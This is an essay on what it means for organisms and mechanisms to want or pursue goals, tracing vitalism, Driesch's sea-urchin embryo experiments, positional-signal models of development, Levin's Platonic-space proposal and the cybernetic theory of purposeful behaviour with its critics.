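# Vitalism, wanting and the causes of goal-directed behaviour

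## What it means to say that something wants

To say that a person wants something is to explain her behaviour by her goal. Suppose someone at a desk reaches for a cup of coffee. Her right hand bumps into a laptop, moves round it and grasps the handle. If she had been holding a phone in that hand, she would have used the other one, and if the cup had been in the kitchen, she would have stood up. A physiologist could describe all these movements, muscle by muscle, without using the word "wants". People also say that mice, embryos, thermostats and chess programs want things, and biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what the word adds to a description of the movements.

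Vitalism, at one extreme, is the view that living things act through a force or principle outside physics and chemistry. Bechtel and Richardson (1998) state in *Vitalism* that it now has no credibility. Yet many people who don't believe in a vital force still feel the intuition behind it, that a mechanism, however elaborate, cannot really want anything.

We use "wants" partly to predict behaviour. The physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Intuitive Self-Models 3: The Homunculus*, says that, in the everyday sense, X wants Y when X seems by its own nature to act in ways we cannot reliably predict, yet we can predict that its actions will tend to result in Y. In his example, an onlooker cannot predict exactly how a coffee drinker's hand will move, but can quite safely predict that she will end up drinking. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, makes a similar point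 by imagining someone dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws give the path of the cannonball. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but anyone guessing where it will go does better to assume that it does not want to hit the ground.

The word "wants" therefore covers what something would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did. Goal-directed behaviour keeps tending towards one outcome and changes course when obstacles appear. The philosopher Ernest Nagel split it into plasticity (the system can reach the goal from several starting points and by several paths) and persistence (it compensates for disturbances). A marble released anywhere in a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom, but nobody thinks it is trying to, so Nagel added a further condition to exclude it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds that condition obscure and argues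 that no definition in terms of behaviour alone has worked. Such a definition has to exclude the marble, identify which of several outcomes is the goal, and count a salmon as goal-directed even if the stream it is swimming home to has dried up.

Wanting can also occur with no movement at all. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but a person may long for coffee and stay in her chair because the kitchen is cold. On the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to want something is therefore to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This shifts the question from a person's movements to the state behind them, and the real disagreement is about what kind of state that is.

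### Three distinctions

Teleology is explaining something by the end it serves or tends towards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out four reasons, listed by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, why biologists have been wary of it: it seems to bring in a life-force, to let the future cause the present, to rule out mechanism, and to attribute minds to things that have none. These objections are separate, and much of the confusion about wanting comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the rest, so it helps to distinguish three questions.

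One distinction is between intrinsic and ascribed goals. A system has an intrinsic goal in its own right, whatever any designer or observer thinks. An ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because doing so describes or predicts its behaviour well. *Portia* spiders will take a long detour that puts their prey out of sight, after what looks like a careful survey of the ground. Experiments that Okasha describes show that the spider steers moment by moment, according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, so any plan is one that observers have ascribed to it. Scrub jays may be different. They put off hiding food while other birds are watching and choose spots the others cannot see, and the researchers who study them insist that only the jays' own beliefs and desires explain this. If they are right, the jay's goal is intrinsic and would exist without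 an observer, but it can still be wholly physical, since nothing in the claim places it outside the jay's brain.

Another question is whether the source of the behaviour is physical or non-physical. The embryologist Hans Driesch thought that an immaterial agent, which he called entelechy, guides an embryo to its complete form. Such an agent, if it existed, could obey a strict law and always respond to the same injury at the same hour with the same repair. Earlier physical events would then determine everything it did, even though it was non-physical.

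An acausal ground is a supposed source of action that no earlier physical event determines. (The term is unrelated to "acausal" trade or decision theory.) Some people think a free choice needs one. But the lack of a determining cause is not evidence of anything immaterial, still less of a desire. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, for example, nothing earlier determines when a radium atom decays, yet the decay is physical and the atom has no desire to decay.

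Proving that the jay's goal is its own therefore does not show that a vital force exists, nor does finding chance events in a neuron show that a wish is present.

### The argument and four replies

The feeling that no mechanism could want anything becomes easier to examine as an argument:

1. Whatever pursues a goal wants that goal.
2. Wanting is an intrinsic property. Whether a thing wants something does not depend on how anyone describes it.
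3. No arrangement of mechanical parts has that property.
4. So wherever a goal seems to be at work, either something non-mechanical is present or nothing is wanted.

Step 1 has had serious defenders, including the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. He held that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting, and that we extend it by analogy to anything driven by an inner state sufficiently like a want. Nagel offered the counterexample of a tadpole, which reliably develops into a frog. He took this to be a clear case of goal-directedness, yet it is hard to see what in the tadpole's genes resembles a desire to become a frog. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole, but adds that Woodfield may still be right about how we use the concept, since people who call such processes goal-directed may be anthropomorphising a little.

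Step 2 is obvious in ordinary cases. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay on the dispute over whether organisms are agents, says that a hare running from a fox is really trying to escape, not just appearing to.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, where the word "mechanical" can mean two things. In the early twentieth century, a school of biologists known as organicists agreed with the vitalists that nobody could explain an organism as a collection of separate parts. They thought such an explanation left out organisation, meaning the way the parts depend on one another. Boucher (2026), in *What was really wrong (and right) with vitalism?*, distinguishes them from the vitalists because organisation is not an immaterial ingredient. If "mechanical" means "explicable part by part", an organicist can accept the entire argument and take the non-mechanical something in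 its conclusion to be organisation. The argument threatens a physical account of wanting only if "mechanical parts" means physical parts in any organisation whatever, so that is the version worth testing.

Byrnes suggests that step 3 feels so obvious because the everyday idea of a wanter includes unpredictability as part of the thing's own nature, which leaves no room for a deterministic cause behind the wanting. Intuitively, hunger can incline a person to eat, but a cause that made her eating inevitable would make her a mere machine. Anyone who tries to imagine a mechanism that wants therefore runs into a contradiction, and mistakes a feature of the everyday concept for a fact about mechanisms. This explanation seems plausible, but Byrnes argues mostly from introspection and everyday examples, and explaining where a belief comes from does not show that it is false.

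There are four main ways to respond.

One view, which denies step 2, is that wanting is only ascribed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we ascribe it. We treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If that is all there is to wanting, mechanisms can want things whenever this method works. Okasha finds some support for this sort of view in the variety among supposedly goal-directed things. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream, and psychologists have found that from an early age people see purposes where there are none. Ball raises the objection that the method works very well for the pigeon and not at all for the cannonball, so something about the pigeon must help explain the difference.

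One view is that wanting is a kind of control, which denies step 3. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour under negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and a target state to reduce that gap. Engineers build devices that do this, so on this view some arrangements of mechanical parts do want. The view also implies that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees in the same sense, if not to the same degree, as the woman wants her coffee, which some people are happy to accept.

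Some hold that wanting is intrinsic but physical. They too deny step 3, but they do not have to admit that a thermostat wants anything, because they tie wanting to a more specific physical set-up. Carolyn Morillo identified desires with episodes of pleasure, and those episodes with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Timothy Schroeder identified desire with the learning that the same system drives. Others look to the whole organism and to organisational closure, an arrangement in which a system's parts produce and maintain one another, and so the whole. As Ball puts it, a robot has a goal that its designer imposed, whereas an organism generates its own. It is hard to say why one physical set-up should count as wanting and another should not. Schroeder's theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and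 learn in the right way, and many people will think that the theory is then no longer about desire. Galen Strawson, by contrast, held that desire requires consciousness. Anyone who agrees with him will find step 3 as hard to dismiss as the claim that no mechanism is conscious.

One response is to accept the argument as sound and hold that a non-mechanical ground exists. The vitalists took this position about life, and it is open to anyone who thinks that a voluntary choice starts something no earlier event determined. Its defenders have to explain what the extra ingredient does that the parts do not.

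A person could consistently accept all three premises and choose the other half of the conclusion, that nothing is wanted. The ethologist David McFarland came close to this view. He held that even human behaviour is not truly goal-directed, and that natural selection has built us to believe it is. His reason was that he did not believe in mental representations in general, a position few others have shared.

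### Inner ends and vital forces

These positions long predate the study of feedback and dopamine. In the *Timaeus*, Plato put the source of purpose outside living things, in a divine craftsman who makes them after the pattern of eternal Forms. Aristotle thought that a developing organism has its own internal principle of change, and that the end it develops towards is intrinsic to its nature. In the *Physics* he called it absurd to deny a purpose merely because we do not see the agent deliberating. Whether such ends require anything beyond the physical is a separate question, and Bechtel and Richardson consider it problematic to call Aristotle a vitalist.

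Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that we cannot help understanding organisms as if they had purposes, and that the purpose we see is a product of our limited faculties. This sounds like ascription, but he also thought that organisms resist mechanical explanation. A tree regrows lost branches and seeds other trees, whereas a watch does not repair itself or produce other watches, so we regard the tree, but not the watch, as a natural purpose.

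Theories of vital forces in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were a reaction to Descartes, who had declared animals to be automata. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat sorted the body into twenty-one kinds of tissue and attributed to them two vital properties, sensibility and contractility, which he considered as basic to matter as gravity. Because living tissue resists ordinary physical and chemical processes that would destroy it, he concluded that those processes could not explain it. In 1842, the chemist Justus Liebig proposed that a vital force regulates the chemistry of digestion and growth, and that it appears when particles of matter come together in a certain arrangement. It is doubtful that Liebig was a vitalist under Boucher's narrow definition, which requires the extra ingredient to be immaterial.

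The best-known objection to all this came from the biologist T. H. Huxley, who in his 1868 lecture *On the Physical Basis of Life* criticised the popular idea that life works through matter but is independent of it. "What better philosophical status has 'vitality' than 'aquosity'?" he asked, aquosity being a supposed wateriness added to hydrogen and oxygen to explain water. He compared this to explaining a roasting spit by its inherent "meat-roasting quality". His grandson Julian Huxley made the same objection to the philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that an *élan vital*, or vital impetus, drove evolution and supplied our urges and desires. *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* recounts that Julian responded by proposing an *élan locomotif* to explain the railway engine. In each case the supposed force is only a name for what needed explaining.

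Driesch answered that physicists also introduce unobservable forces, such as magnetism, to explain what they observe. According to Boucher, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted the comparison but replied that physicists supply laws, while Driesch had given none for his entelechies. Asking for laws seems to be the right test, and it applies to wanting as much as to life. "She reached for the cup because she wanted coffee" has content because we can use it to predict what she will do if someone moves the cup. But someone who explains wanting through feedback or Dennett's method can make the same prediction, so anyone who proposes a non-mechanical ground for wanting needs to offer a prediction that those accounts don't.

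Biologists still accuse one another of vitalism. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, attack the proposal that every organism, with or without a nervous system, is capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity that physiology, development and natural selection do not explain. They compare this agency to the old vital force. The biologist Sonia Sultan, one of their targets, told Quanta Magazine that she and her colleagues mean "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" and take agency to be a physical outcome of natural processes. If so, she and her critics disagree about whether the concept is useful, not about vitalism.

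Vitalists did more than play with words. Bechtel and Richardson point out that many were accomplished experimenters, including Louis Pasteur, and that they were often right about the failings of the mechanical theories of their time. Driesch began as an experimental embryologist and turned to entelechy only after his sea urchins failed to develop as the leading mechanical theory predicted.

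## Half a sea-urchin embryo that grows into a whole larva

Driesch expected his sea urchins to confirm a theory proposed by August Weismann and, in a similar form, by the embryologist Wilhelm Roux. They supposed that the nucleus of a fertilised egg contains a structure corresponding to the parts of the future animal, and that cell division divides this structure among the new cells. The first division might separate left from right and the next one top from bottom, until each cell had only what it needed to form its own part of the body. In 1888 Roux published a test of the idea on frogs. He killed one of an embryo's first two cells with a hot needle, and the other grew into half an embryo.

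Driesch agreed with Roux, and in 1891 he tried to get the same result more cleanly by separating the two cells. Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* describes how Driesch put about a hundred two-cell embryos in a little sea water and shook them hard for five minutes, which usually gave him about ten separate cells. Embryos shaken too early came out misshapen, and those shaken too late had already begun the next division. He eventually collected about fifty single cells, thirty of which survived the early divisions.

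At first Roux seemed to be right. Each cell divided as if its partner were still attached, so when a normal embryo would have had sixteen cells, there were eight, with the sizes and arrangement of half a normal embryo. By the evening of the first day, about two hundred cells formed a hemisphere, and Driesch noticed that its edge had begun to bend inwards. The next morning he found a small hollow sphere swimming. He still expected it to form half a gut, but it formed a whole one and then a complete larva, smaller than usual but normal in shape. The existing cells had rearranged themselves, rather than budding new tissue from a wound to replace the missing half.

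Driesch then pressed embryos between glass plates, so that the cells divided into a flat sheet. According to Oxford University Press' *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification*, this put nuclei that would normally have gone to the gut region in the region that forms the outer layer. If each nucleus had carried instructions for only one part of the body, the larvae should have been jumbled, but they were normal. Driesch concluded that a cell's fate probably depends, in a general way, on its "relative position" within the whole.

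Roux's frog embryos developed differently partly because he left the dead cell in place. Jesse McClendon got whole embryos from isolated frog cells in 1910. But when a biologist repeated Roux's operation on sea urchins a century later, with the dead cell still attached, the result was whole development anyway, so Kearl goes a little too far in inferring that frogs and sea urchins do not differ in any way that matters here. An experiment by T. H. Morgan helps explain the frog result. He also killed one of the two cells, and found that the survivor formed a half embryo if he left the egg alone but could form a whole one if he turned the egg over, which lets the cell's contents shift. The frog cell could therefore have made a whole embryo, but Roux's procedure prevented it.

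### The argument that no machine could do this

Driesch had good reason to give up Weismann's theory, but he went on to argue that no physical theory could replace it. He used "machine" to mean any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a typical result, so his argument covered much more than clockwork. His *Problem of Individuality* (1914) gives a short version of the argument.

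A sea-urchin embryo soon becomes a blastula, a hollow ball of about a thousand cells. Driesch held that a piece cut from it at random will still form a complete small larva. If a machine inside the blastula produces the larva, then each piece must contain a complete machine. But the cut could have gone anywhere, and a cell in the middle of one possible piece lies at the edge of another. So overlapping pieces of many sizes must all contain the complete machine, and every cell must be able to serve as any part of it. Driesch thought this absurd, because a machine does not stay the same when an arbitrary portion is removed. He believed he had already ruled out purely chemical processes and signals from outside the embryo, so he concluded that something non-physical was responsible.

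He also put the problem as a formula. What a cell X will become (he called this its prospective value) is

p.v.(X) = f(s, l, E),

where s is the size of the piece, l is the position of the cell in it, and E is whatever stays the same in every case and gives the larva its normal proportions. The size and position vary with the cut. The puzzle was what E could be, and he chose the letter because he meant to call it entelechy.

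He also drew evidence from *Clavellina*, a small sea squirt with a large gill chamber. If an experimenter cuts off the gill chamber and then cuts it in two, in any direction, each piece can shrink to a tiny ball, rest for some days and turn into a complete little animal.

Driesch gave two further proofs. One starts from the ovary, where a single cell divides thousands of times and every resulting egg can form a whole animal. He asked how a complicated machine could divide again and again and stay whole. The proof wrongly assumes that dividing a thing means sharing it out. Cells copy their DNA before they divide, a mechanism that nobody knew of in 1914.

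The other proof is about human action, so it comes closer to wanting. A phonograph plays back the sounds it recorded, but a person recombines what she has learned. She also responds in the same way to a sentence whether she hears it in English, German or French, though the sounds are different. Yet from a change of one consonant, *mein* to *dein*, she can learn that her own father has died and not the speaker's. Driesch thought no machine could respond to the whole of a stimulus in this way. He was right about phonographs, but he had no argument that covered every possible machine, and translation software now does something close to what he described.

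Driesch warned against thinking of entelechy as a wish to be a whole sea urchin. He said that his proofs established only an agent that is not physical or chemical, and that "non-mechanical" does not mean "psychical". So even if he was right about embryos, he had not shown that they have desires.

### Acting without supplying energy

If entelechy pushed matter around, it would seem to need energy. Physiologists had found that organisms obey the conservation of energy. Driesch accepted this, and he did not think entelechy was a kind of energy. He also rejected a proposal he attributed to Descartes, that the soul changes the direction in which matter moves without changing the amount of energy. An agent that could redirect matter at will should have been able to do almost anything, but the embryos of marine animals develop only if the water contains a specific combination of salts.

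Driesch himself proposed that entelechy suspends events. In his account, the chemistry in every cell of the embryo has prepared the same large number of possible events. Entelechy holds them back, then lets different ones happen in different cells. It adds no energy, because each event uses energy that was already there. It can only release what the chemistry has prepared, so it fails when the salts are missing. Driesch insisted that releasing an event is not like pulling out a catch, because even that takes a little energy.

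In *Entelechy and Energy*, Chen (2024) reconsiders the version of this theory in Driesch's earlier book, *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, and compares entelechy to Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary being who sits at a tiny door between two containers of gas and lets only fast molecules through one way and only slow ones through the other. One side heats up and the other cools down, though the demon does no work on the gas. The total energy stays the same, but the demon has broken the second law of thermodynamics, under which such temperature differences do not arise by themselves. Chen says that Driesch's account raises the possibility that entelechy could also break this law without changing the total energy.

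The proposal contains no contradiction and conserves energy, but it is much less modest than it sounds. If entelechy holds back a reaction that would otherwise go ahead, the molecules are not doing what the laws of chemistry predict, even though the energy balances. Driesch's theory therefore implies that an embryo contains reactions that have stalled without any physical obstacle, and a chemist could look for them.

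Entelechy also needs information about where a cell is and how much of the embryo is left, so that it can release the right event in the right cell. Physicists have mostly concluded that a physical demon could not violate the second law, because keeping and erasing its records of the molecules would produce at least as much entropy as its sorting removed. A non-physical agent might escape this limit, but we would still need to explain how it gets the information.

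When we ask why entelechy releases this event here, the only answer is that a whole larva requires it, which is what we wanted to explain. Driesch claimed that his formula could predict where a given part would form when the polyp *Tubularia* regrows its head. But those predictions use the size of the piece, the position of the cut and the polyp's normal proportions. They would be the same if E stood for something physical, so Carnap's complaint about missing laws is hard to answer.

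### Thirty cells in a row

The alternative is that every cell carries the same full set of instructions and uses chemical signals to respond to its position. The biologist Lewis Wolpert set out the idea in the late 1960s with the example of a French flag, which keeps its three equal stripes whatever its size.

Take a row of 30 cells that has to form three regions of ten, called A, B and C. The left end releases a chemical and keeps its concentration there at 90 units. The right end destroys the chemical and keeps it at zero. In between, the chemical spreads by diffusion and settles into a straight slope, so that at distance x along a row of length L the concentration is

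C(x) = 90 × (1 − x/L).

Every cell follows the same rule. It becomes A above 60 units, B between 30 and 60, and C below 30. Measured at the middle of each cell, the tenth has 61.5 units and becomes A, while the eleventh has 58.5 and becomes B. The twentieth has 31.5 and becomes B, while the twenty-first has 28.5 and becomes C. This gives three regions of ten cells each.

If the right-hand 15 cells are removed before any cell's fate is fixed, and the new right end starts to destroy the chemical as the old one did, L becomes 15 and the slope is twice as steep. The fifth cell now has 63 units and the sixth has 57, while the tenth has 33 and the eleventh has 27. The same rule therefore gives three regions of five cells. The tenth cell, which would have become part of A, becomes part of B, and the concentration around it is the only signal it needs that the other half is missing.

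If instead the cut changes nothing at the new end and each cell keeps its concentration, the row forms ten cells of A, five of B and none of C. This is half a pattern, like Roux's half frog. The details in his eggs were surely different, but the example shows how the same cells with the same rule can produce a whole or a half, depending on whether the ends reset.

Driesch was right that no single layout could be present in every overlapping piece of the blastula, but he was wrong to think that a physical explanation needs one. In the row, each cell has the complete instructions, and the pattern does not exist anywhere until the cells produce it. In terms of his formula, s and l determine the concentration, and E is the rule together with the chemistry of the two ends.

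Driesch came close to this explanation himself. He imagined a compound that breaks down into three substances, two of which collect at opposite ends of the embryo. He noted that a piece of the embryo would then keep the same proportions as the whole. He rejected this as a general theory because a body has many more parts than materials. Muscle and nerve each appear in many different places, and the bones of a foot differ in shape though they are all bone. But this objection holds only if the substance that marks a place is also the substance the part is made of. A signal can instead affect which genes a cell switches on, and through them how the cell divides, moves and sticks to its neighbours. A few signals in different combinations can therefore mark many places.

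The example makes several assumptions. A new end has to form at the right strength. The cells have to keep track of which end is which, perhaps as Driesch once suggested when he compared the smallest parts of the egg to little magnets. The slope has to settle before the cells commit to a type, and they have to respond differently to concentrations of 61.5 and 58.5 units. The chemical also has to be destroyed at the far end. If it only spread from the left and decayed along the way, each concentration would stay at roughly the same distance from the left end, and half a row would again form about ten cells of A and five of B. A real embryo also has three dimensions and many more than three kinds of cell.

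Biologists now know some of the signals that sea urchin embryos use, and the system is more complicated than a simple gradient. At the lower pole of the embryo, a protein called β-catenin builds up in the nuclei and switches on genes for the gut and skeleton. If experimenters block it, the embryo forms neither. Another protein, Nodal, marks the side where the mouth will be. Cells that receive Nodal make more of it, along with an inhibitor that spreads further and stops the rest of the embryo from making Nodal. A circuit like this should be able to establish one mouth side in half an embryo as well as in a whole one, because it depends on signals between cells rather than on a fixed map.

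It also matters what each half contains. The first two divisions of a sea-urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets some of the upper material and some of the lower. The third division is horizontal. *Isolation and Transplantation Experiments*, by the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius, recounts Curt Herbst's discovery that sea water without calcium loosens the contact between the cells. Hörstadius therefore no longer needed to shake his embryos to separate them. When he divided eight-cell embryos from top to bottom, the halves could form whole larvae. When he divided them across the middle, the upper half became a hollow ball covered in beating hairs, with no gut, and the lower half formed a gut but not a normal larva. In later experiments he added four of the small cells from the lower pole to an upper half, and it formed a nearly normal larva.

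If entelechy could make a whole out of any large enough piece, the direction of the cut should not have mattered. Driesch could explain why it did, because he thought entelechy depends on its materials, and he sometimes limited his claim about equal potential to cells arranged around the top-to-bottom axis. But with that limit, a whole larva forms when the signals and materials for one are present and not otherwise, and adding the missing cells restores it. Entelechy then doesn't change what we should expect to see.

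How much an embryo can repair depends on the species and on how its egg distributes its contents. *Mosaic Development In Ascidian Eggs* reports that in Chabry's 1887 experiments on one sea squirt, isolated cells formed only the parts they would have formed in the intact embryo, although Driesch and Henry Crampton later got whole larvae from isolated cells of two other species. Driesch and Morgan cut some material from the side of comb jelly eggs but left the nuclei intact, and the resulting larvae had the same defects as larvae grown from one of the first two cells.

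### Patterns from a Platonic space

The American biologist Michael Levin has recently made a new case for a non-physical contribution to form. His laboratory at Tufts University studies how the electrical states of cells affect the shape a tissue grows into. His group took pieces of planarian flatworms and briefly blocked the channels that connect neighbouring cells. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these worms again, in plain water, they regrew two heads, though nobody had altered their genes. Levin and his colleagues have also let skin cells from frog embryos form clumps, called xenobots, which swim using beating hairs. Xenobots can push loose cells into piles that turn into new swimming clumps.

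No ancestor of the frog lived as a xenobot, and Levin says in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* that organisms like these have no history of selection that would predict their large-scale form and behaviour. He looks for the source elsewhere, starting with mathematics. Some mathematical truths, such as the value of e, would be the same whatever the constants of physics were, and he thinks that we discover them. They also affect what happens in the world. In *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology*, Segall (2024) reports a conversation in which Levin imagines evolution searching for a particular triangle. Once evolution has found two of the angles, it doesn't have to search for the third, because the first two determine it.

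So far this is ordinary Platonism about mathematics, which many mathematicians accept. Levin suggests that the same non-physical space also contains more active patterns, including ways of behaving and goal states such as the shape a body regrows towards. He thinks that these patterns, and minds too, enter physical things that have a suitable structure.

Levin's *Ingressing Minds* (2025) says that the patterns enter machines as well as organisms, so his view is not vitalism as this report uses the term. Driesch's view required living things to differ from machines, but Levin denies that there is a sharp difference and thinks he has found such patterns even in very simple computer programs. He still agrees with Driesch that part of the source is non-physical, and acknowledges that models like his are dualist and out of favour.

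The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger criticised Levin in a blog post called "Why TAME is lame". TAME is Levin's framework, "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere". In Segall's reading, Jaeger's main scientific complaint is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Jaeger wrote the post before *Ingressing Minds*, and his complaint is about how much one physical mechanism contributes to these processes. Settling that question would neither rule out Levin's Platonic space nor provide evidence for it.

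The experiments themselves do not seem to require a non-physical cause. The two-headed worms show that something besides the DNA sequence can store a body plan, but the electrical state of a tissue is as physical as its genes. Evolution selected the cells that make up the xenobots, though not the clumps themselves. The skin of a frog embryo has beating hairs that move fluid over its surface, and a small loose clump with such hairs will move itself. The clump's behaviour may still be very hard to predict, but that is true of many physical systems.

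Levin's account of causation raises a further problem. Under one of his two definitions, A causes B if changing A would have changed B. β-catenin meets this definition because an experimenter can block it. But Levin places mathematical truths outside physics because nothing physical can alter them, so nobody can change the sum of a triangle's angles to see whether an embryo comes out differently. Under his other definition, A causes B if it gives the most insightful explanation of why B happened. Mathematics often does, but many people would call that explanation without causation, and Levin admits that this definition makes causes relative to an observer.

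Nathan Sweet, a reader of Segall's essay, asks what the non-physical space adds in practice. He imagines an engineer who claims that her design program searches an eternal space of possible bridges. If her claim changes no prediction about which bridges the program finds, or how long it takes, then the eternal space adds nothing to the engineering. Levin has a research programme that might meet this challenge. He wants to measure how much effort evolution or an engineer puts into a system, compare it with the form and behaviour that come out, and map which structures bring in which patterns. He would need the map to predict what a new kind of xenobot does where a good physical model of its cells gets it wrong. Showing that more comes out than anyone put in would not be enough, since that already happens with the triangle.

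## The homing torpedo and the thermostat

Driesch's phonograph played the same thing whatever happened around it, but by the Second World War engineers were building weapons that chased their targets. A torpedo of this kind could have an underwater microphone on each side of its nose and a circuit that compares how loud the sound is at each. If the noise of a ship's propellers is louder on the left, the circuit turns the rudder to the left. As the nose turns towards the ship, the two sounds become more equal and the rudder straightens. If the ship then changes course, one side becomes louder and the rudder moves again. The torpedo has no map or planned route, yet it can start from many different places and follow a ship that dodges.

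This is a simple form of negative feedback. The sound reaching the microphones moves the rudder, which turns the torpedo and so changes the sound they pick up. The feedback is negative because each correction shrinks the difference that produced it. If a mechanic crossed the two wires, noise on the left would turn the torpedo to the right, the difference would grow, and the torpedo would head away from the ship. It would still have the same parts and obey the same laws of physics. Whether it steers toward ships or away from them depends on how the parts connect, which is the sort of thing the organicists meant by organisation.

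Feedback can also fail because the corrections are too strong or come too late. The nose swings past the ship, the other microphone picks up a much louder sound, and the torpedo swings back even further. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes something very similar in people with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest. But when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. *The Things We Do*, a book about purpose and behaviour, points out that purpose appears in the index of Wiener's later *Cybernetics* only in "purpose tremor", the name of this disorder.

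### Purpose without a cause in the future

Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They classify behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately ignore what is inside. They define behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. This covers nearly everything, so they divide it up.

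Rosenblueth and his colleagues call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the bird only controls energy that stays in the air around it. Active behaviour can be random or purposeful. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Purposeful behaviour does not always need feedback while it is happening. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from its eyes could reach its muscles in time to change the movement. When feedback does guide the movement, they call the behaviour teleological.

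They then separate feedback that involves prediction from feedback that doesn't. An amoeba follows whatever it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a bow and arrow requires still more prediction. They think a rat's or a dog's nervous system probably limits it to the simpler predictions, and that this might be part of what sets people apart.

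"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts only some machines as purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement isn't heading for any particular final condition. A gun fires wherever its owner points it, even at random. By contrast, the paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

This let scientists talk about purpose without implying that a later event causes an earlier one, the idea that had done most to discredit such talk. Suppose the torpedo turns left at noon and hits the ship at five past. A difference between two sounds at noon causes the turn. The later explosion does not, since the torpedo would have turned in exactly the same way if the ship had escaped.

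When the cat runs to where it predicts the mouse will be, it relies on where the mouse was a moment ago and how it was moving. If the mouse doubles back, the cat arrives at the wrong place, which would be odd if the mouse's future position were guiding it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) makes the same point about someone looking for misplaced car keys, or finding her way down to the garage in a power cut. She knows what she wants, and past experience guides her to it.

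Rosenblueth and colleagues were more cautious about causes than this. They said that causality was beyond the scope of their essay, and that purposefulness as they defined it does not depend on causes of either kind. But they insisted that the opposite of teleology in their sense is non-teleology, not determinism. A machine with feedback can be just as deterministic as one without it. If they were right, behaviour can be deterministic and still have a purpose, which removes one reason people give for thinking that no mechanism could want anything.

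"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that the torpedo's purpose is intrinsic, which is in tension with its definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The paper admits that this wording is vague, but replies that we already know of purposes that are not a matter of interpretation, namely our own. When a person decides to drink from a glass, she chooses to drink, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order, and the movements follow. The paper treats this as a physiological fact and argues that experimenters who stimulated the brain's motor regions could not reproduce a voluntary action because they set off the movement without the purpose. However, this makes purpose something inside the person, and the paper's aim was to classify behaviour without looking inside.

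### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that, under its definition of behaviour, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also complained that its definition of purpose depends on the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow use once and never explain. The word ordinarily means only that two things are related to each other in some way. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall has reached a definite spatial relation to the wall, but nobody supposes that this was its purpose. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without implicitly relying on human purposes.

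Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They argued that observers can test for purpose by putting an object in a range of situations. If it changes what it does in each so as to reach the same result, that is evidence that the result is its goal. This ability comes in degrees, so they saw no need for a sharp line between purposeful and non-purposeful behaviour. They also denied that a machine gets its goal from its designer's intention, a view that would make the torpedo's purpose a human one. Tugby (2024), in the book *Teleology*, reports their example of a weapon built for one purpose that persistently pursues and kills people its designer never meant to harm.

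*The Things We Do* quotes another of their examples, in which a car guided by either a driver or a mechanism pursues a man. The man would have good reason to run in either case, and someone who could see only the car's path would have the same evidence of a purpose in both.

But their reply also widened the concept. Tugby notes that they seemed happy to count a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as goal-directed. This looks like a change of mind, because the 1943 essay used a roulette wheel as its example of a machine designed to have no purpose. A weighted wheel does favour a result, but whoever spins it supplies the energy. That makes it passive by the earlier classification, so the question of its purpose should not arise.

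Taylor gave the example of a pendulum that returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Anyone who counts the compass as goal-directed will find it hard to exclude the pendulum. Nagel thought that unless a definition excluded such cases, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the word would no longer distinguish anything. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau shows how hard it is to exclude them by requiring more complexity. If goal-directed systems need at least two independent variables, we can hang the pendulum's weight from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If they need two independent forces that restore the goal state, we can put a magnet under a steel weight. In each case the pendulum meets the requirement without trying to do anything.

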